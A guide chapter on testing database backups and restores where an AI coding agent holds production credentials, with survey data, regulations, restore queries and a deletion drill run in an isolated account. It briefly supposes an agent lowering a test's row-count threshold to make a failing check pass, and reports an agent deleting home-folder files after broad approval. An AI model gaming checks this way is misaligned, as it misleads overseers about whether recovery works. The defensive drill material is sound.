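Backup vendors' published figures vary with what they count. Keepit's *Annual Data Report 2026* (2026) uses records of what its customers did during 2025, which are better evidence than survey answers would be. Nine in ten enterprises had validated bulk recovery, but according to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), one attempt was enough to count, and testing was neither frequent nor systematic. According to MSP Channel's *Backing up for the future*, 90% of restore activity was downloading single files, and testing did not increase after widely reported outages. Keepit backs up online services such as Microsoft 365 and Salesforce, so these figures don't cover production databases. They also come from organizations that had already bought a backup service.

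Keepit's customers tested recovery of identity systems, which control who can log in, a quarter as often as recovery of office software. Quest Software (2026), which sells recovery tools for identity systems, surveyed 650 IT and security leaders about their disaster recovery for these systems. Fewer than a quarter tested it every six months, and 24% never did. Database recovery also depends on identity systems, because administrators must log in before they can restore anything.

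Dell Technologies, another company that sells backup systems, surveyed 850 IT decision makers for its *Global Data Protection Index* (2026). It found that 99% had a cyber resilience strategy, but 57% did not contain and recover effectively in their last test or incident. The 57% figure combines tests with real attacks, and containment with recovery, so it is weak evidence of whether the backups worked.

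These sources suggest that most of the organizations they counted have restored something at least once and that fewer do so regularly. None measures how often operators restore a production database as a test, or whether anyone first tries to delete the backups with an agent's credentials.

### What the rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Article 11 requires them to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Article 12 requires periodic tests of backup and restoration procedures. A firm that restores data on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source, and it must check the integrity of the data after an incident.

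The CIS Controls, a voluntary security standard, set a shorter interval of at least once a quarter. Item 11.5 of the *Controls Assessment Specification* explains how to assess compliance. The organization restores a sample of its backups to a temporary location and counts how many work properly. It needs to know beforehand what a properly working restored backup looks like, which takes some preparation.

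| Rule | Who has to follow it | How often to test |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Recovery plans at least yearly; backup procedures "periodically" |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organizations that process personal data under EU law | "Regularly", for security measures in general |
| CIS safeguard 11.5 | Nobody by law; recommended except at the most basic level | At least quarterly, on a sample |
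| Essential Eight | Most Australian federal bodies at the second level | During disaster recovery exercises, with no set interval |

Random sampling can leave a database untested for a long time. If a company with 40 databases picks four at random each quarter, each database has a 66% chance of not being picked all year. Testing them in turn is better, but a full round takes two and a half years. The company should test its most important databases every time and rotate through the others.

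### How the agents' own recovery tools have done

Coding agents come with their own recovery tools, such as an undo command or a saved checkpoint. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of how well these tools work in real use. The study covers 50 systems: 26 coding-agent harnesses (the programs that run a model's commands on a user's machine), 12 runtimes for long-running agents, and 12 research prototypes.

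For each system, the study looked for eight recovery mechanisms. It found 128 reports of someone using one in a real run, all from the 38 harnesses and long-running systems. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partially in 54, and the recovery failed in 45. The other 10 were unclear.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
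| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and automatic checks | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for outside effects | 0 | 0 |

Some of these tools worked as designed, but the user still lost data. A user of Aider, a coding agent, ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a revert undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. A Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stuck package installation, and the agent then deleted files across their home folders. In the reports about checkpoints, some sessions resumed without their settings, and others resumed only after the user deleted old lock files by hand.

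The 14 out of 15 figure can't be read as rollback's failure rate. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was a GitHub issue, and a developer whose undo command works has no reason to open one. The study also recorded only the strongest evidence for each pairing of a system and a mechanism, so a thousand successful rollbacks in one product could count once or not at all. Finally, the study covered recovery of the agent's run rather than recovery of a production database.

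Language models did most of the classification. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each rated all 50 systems without seeing the other's ratings. They agreed on 298 of the 400 ratings of mechanisms, but on only 21 of the 50 ratings of how far each system was in production use. Agents settled the disagreements and rechecked the strongest claims, which changed 10 labels. Hapuarachchi then compared every final label and outcome with the evidence, but no second person independently checked them.

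The research prototypes, by contrast, came with 56 stated recovery guarantees, 12 of them with a formal definition or proof, but Hapuarachchi found no evidence of any guarantee holding in real operation. Six of the 12 document compensation for outside effects, as the agent transaction systems do, but no harness offers it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, reports that the literature covers storing and retrieving an agent's state more than recovering it, and calls rollback the rarest capability.

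Operators can learn the most from the individual failures. Before relying on an agent's undo command, a developer can try it in a scratch repository that contains uncommitted work and edits by a sub-agent. Logs are also worth keeping somewhere safe, because they were the only mechanism with many reports and no outright failure.

### Running a restore test

The shop should restore into an account isolated from production, with outgoing email and real payments switched off. A test has six steps:

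1. Somebody chooses a moment for an imagined mistake, without telling the person who will do the restoring.
2. That person finds the right backup, starts a clock and restores it, following the written procedure.
3. She checks the number of rows, the newest record and the links between tables.
4. She starts the website against the copy, logs in as a customer, opens an old invoice and places a test order with the payment service in test mode.
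5. She stops the clock and compares the results with the recovery objectives.
6. She corrects the procedure wherever she had to improvise, and deletes the copy.

For a PostgreSQL dump, steps 2 and 3 might look like this:

```bash
createdb restore_test
time pg_restore --exit-on-error --dbname=restore_test shop.dump
```

```sql
-- How many orders are there, and how recent is the newest?
SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM orders;

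-- Order lines whose order is missing (should be 0)
SELECT count(*)
FROM order_lines AS l
LEFT JOIN orders AS o ON o.id = l.order_id
WHERE o.id IS NULL;

-- Foreign keys, and whether PostgreSQL has checked the data against them
SELECT conname, convalidated FROM pg_constraint WHERE contype = 'f';
```

Without *--exit-on-error*, *pg_restore* carries on after a failed command and only counts the errors at the end.

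The shop should compare the row count with the payment service's list of charges, as it would in a real recovery, because the backup and the live table may match even if an agent deleted half the orders last week.

To measure the data lost, the shop subtracts the time of the newest restored record from the time of the imagined mistake:

data lost = time of the mistake − time of the newest restored record

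The result of a recovery test depends on when the simulated deletion happens. The shop starts a ten-minute backup at 13:20 and another at 14:10. If an agent deletes the server at 13:31, the newest copy is 11 minutes old. If the agent deletes it at 14:19, the second backup never finishes, so the newest copy is 59 minutes old, just inside the one-hour RPO. A team that always tests right after a backup would miss this case.

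The shop should compare the measured time with the 2 hours 45 minutes it has left for restoration, not with the full four hours. The test also has to include slow first queries and the time spent setting up network rules, which are missed if the shop times only *pg_restore*.

A restored copy may work but still contain bad data. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Todd Thiemann warns that the latest backup can bring back poisoned data, so a team also has to show that the restored version is safe to run. The shop could test this by planting a wrong price in a test database, letting several backups run, and checking whether the person restoring it chooses a backup from before the change.

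### A drill with the agent's credentials

An ordinary restore test starts with the backups intact. Jarmak points out that a recovery procedure can pass its test even though it depends on credentials that, if misused, would also destroy the means of recovery. A team can check for this weakness by attacking a copy of its own setup.

The copy needs the same access policies, backup schedule and locks as production. It also needs to be in separate accounts and contain no credentials that work in production. Its locked backups should have the shortest retention period the lock allows, to limit the cost.

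A script should make the calls, using every credential that the agent's process can read. Asking the agent to do it would mix up two questions, since a model may decline to delete a backup that its credentials would let it delete. The script should first confirm which account it is in:

```bash
ACCOUNT=$(aws sts get-caller-identity --query Account --output text)
[ "$ACCOUNT" = "$DRILL_ACCOUNT" ] || exit 1

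# Turn off automated backups, which also deletes the existing ones
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-drill \
    --backup-retention-period 0 --apply-immediately

# Delete the server and whatever backups remain
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-drill \
    --skip-final-snapshot --delete-automated-backups

# Try to become an administrator of the backup account
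aws sts assume-role --role-session-name drill \
    --role-arn "arn:aws:iam::$DRILL_BACKUP_ACCOUNT:role/backup-admin"
```

A fuller list for the shop would include these attempts:

| Attempt | Result the shop needs |
|---|---|
| Delete all rows in the orders table | Success is acceptable, because the agent works on this table |
| Turn off deletion protection and delete the server | Refusal |
| Delete a backup in the separate account | Refusal |
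| Upload an empty file under a backup's name | The earlier version survives |
| Shorten the retention period | Refusal |
| Remove the tag that puts the database on the backup schedule | Refusal, or an alarm within 26 hours |
| Schedule the backup's encryption key for deletion | Refusal |

The team should read the error messages. "Access denied" is the right kind of refusal, but "not found" may only mean that the script has the wrong region or a misspelt name, and the real backup could be unprotected. As a control, the team should therefore check that each harmful call succeeds when an administrator makes it on a scratch backup without a lock.

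The permitted operations need testing as well. The nightly job must still be able to add a backup, and the recovery administrator must be able to read and decrypt it.

If the attempt to delete the server failed, an administrator deletes it, because next time the agent might find a stronger credential. The team then restores from what is left. Whoever does the restore must not use the laptop or any login that the script could reach. If she has to fetch a password from that laptop, the drill has failed, even if the data comes back.

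This kind of drill would take the shop an afternoon, and is worth running every quarter and after any change to the agent's access. The shop can run the restoration alone more often, since a program can do most of it.

### What a series of passed drills proves

A team that has passed every drill so far may still have a recovery process that fails quite often. If *n* comparable drills have all succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is:

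upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With four successful drills out of four, this gives an upper limit of 53% on the failure rate. If recovery failed 53% of the time, four successes in a row would still happen in about 5% of cases (0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47), and a higher failure rate would make them even less likely.

| Drills without a failure | How long it takes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that affects one restoration in ten |
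|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One year, quarterly | 53% | 66% |
| 12 | One year, monthly | 22% | 28% |
| 60 | Five years, monthly | 5% | 0.2% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the evidence leaves plausible, not an estimate of the actual rate. A team with four passes may well have a failure rate of 2%, but it can't show this from the drills alone. It would need 299 passes to get the bound below 1%.

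The first drill is much more useful than you would guess from these numbers, because one attempt finds any fault that breaks every restoration, such as GitLab's missing dumps, a lost encryption key or a backup of the wrong database. Later drills are for finding faults that appear only sometimes, such as a backup that fails when it overlaps with a large import.

The arithmetic holds only if the drills are comparable and independent. Restoring the same file 12 times in one afternoon is closer to one drill than to 12. Restoring a deleted table provides little evidence about recovering from the loss of the whole account. After five years of monthly drills, the shop has probably changed its database version, its agent and half its scripts, so the early successes are weak evidence about the current system.

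If one of 12 drills fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 34%, compared with 22% if none fail. Once the team has fixed the cause, the earlier results no longer describe the current system, so the cautious approach is to start counting again.

### Automated restore tests

After its data loss, GitLab planned automated tests of its database restorations. Cloud services now offer such tests. With AWS Backup, for example, the owner sets a schedule and chooses which backups are eligible. AWS then picks one, restores it to a new resource, reports whether the restoration finished, and later deletes the copy. By itself, this covers only the third row of the table of checks. To check the data too, the owner has to supply a program that queries the restored database and reports whether its contents are right.

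The main benefit is that problems come to light sooner. If a change breaks the backups at a random moment, a quarterly test finds it after about 45 days on average and 91 days at worst. A weekly test finds it after three or four days on average. The interval also has to fit the retention window:

time between tests + time to repair the backups < retention window

The shop keeps locked backups for 35 days. With a quarterly test, every good copy could expire before anyone learned that the new ones were useless. A weekly test leaves four weeks to fix the problem before the last good copy expires.

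Testing a small database costs very little. If a test server costs 10 cents an hour and the shop needs it for two hours a week, it pays about $10 a year. The larger retailer, with 500 GB, might need a server at $2 an hour for three hours, or $312 a year for weekly tests. Transfer fees can be much higher. At an assumed nine cents per GB, fetching 500 GB from another provider adds $45 per test, or $2,340 a year. The retailer could reduce those fees to $180 a year by testing the copy in the same region every week and the outside copy once a quarter. Staff time would then be the largest expense. A quarterly drill that occupies two employees for four hours, at $60 an hour each, costs $1,920 a year.

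The manual drills are still necessary, because a scheduled job tests only what its author thought of. It usually restores one database and leaves out the photos, DNS records and passwords. It has its own login, so it keeps passing when the employees who would do a real restoration have lost theirs. It doesn't have to discover the damage, choose between two plausible backups or merge the old orders with the new ones. Because it runs with almost identical settings every night, 60 passes in two months support the 5% bound only for that routine.

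An agent can also break the test. For example, if the restored orders table has fewer rows than the check requires, and somebody asks the agent to get the failing test to pass, the agent could lower the required number. The checks should therefore be in a repository that the agent can't change, and a test that hasn't run for a week should set off the same alarm as one that has failed.

Teams that expect to use an agent during recovery should practise at least once without it. ITPro describes overlapping outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early September that lasted two to three hours. An outage that long could use up half the shop's recovery time before the agent was available to draft the merge query.
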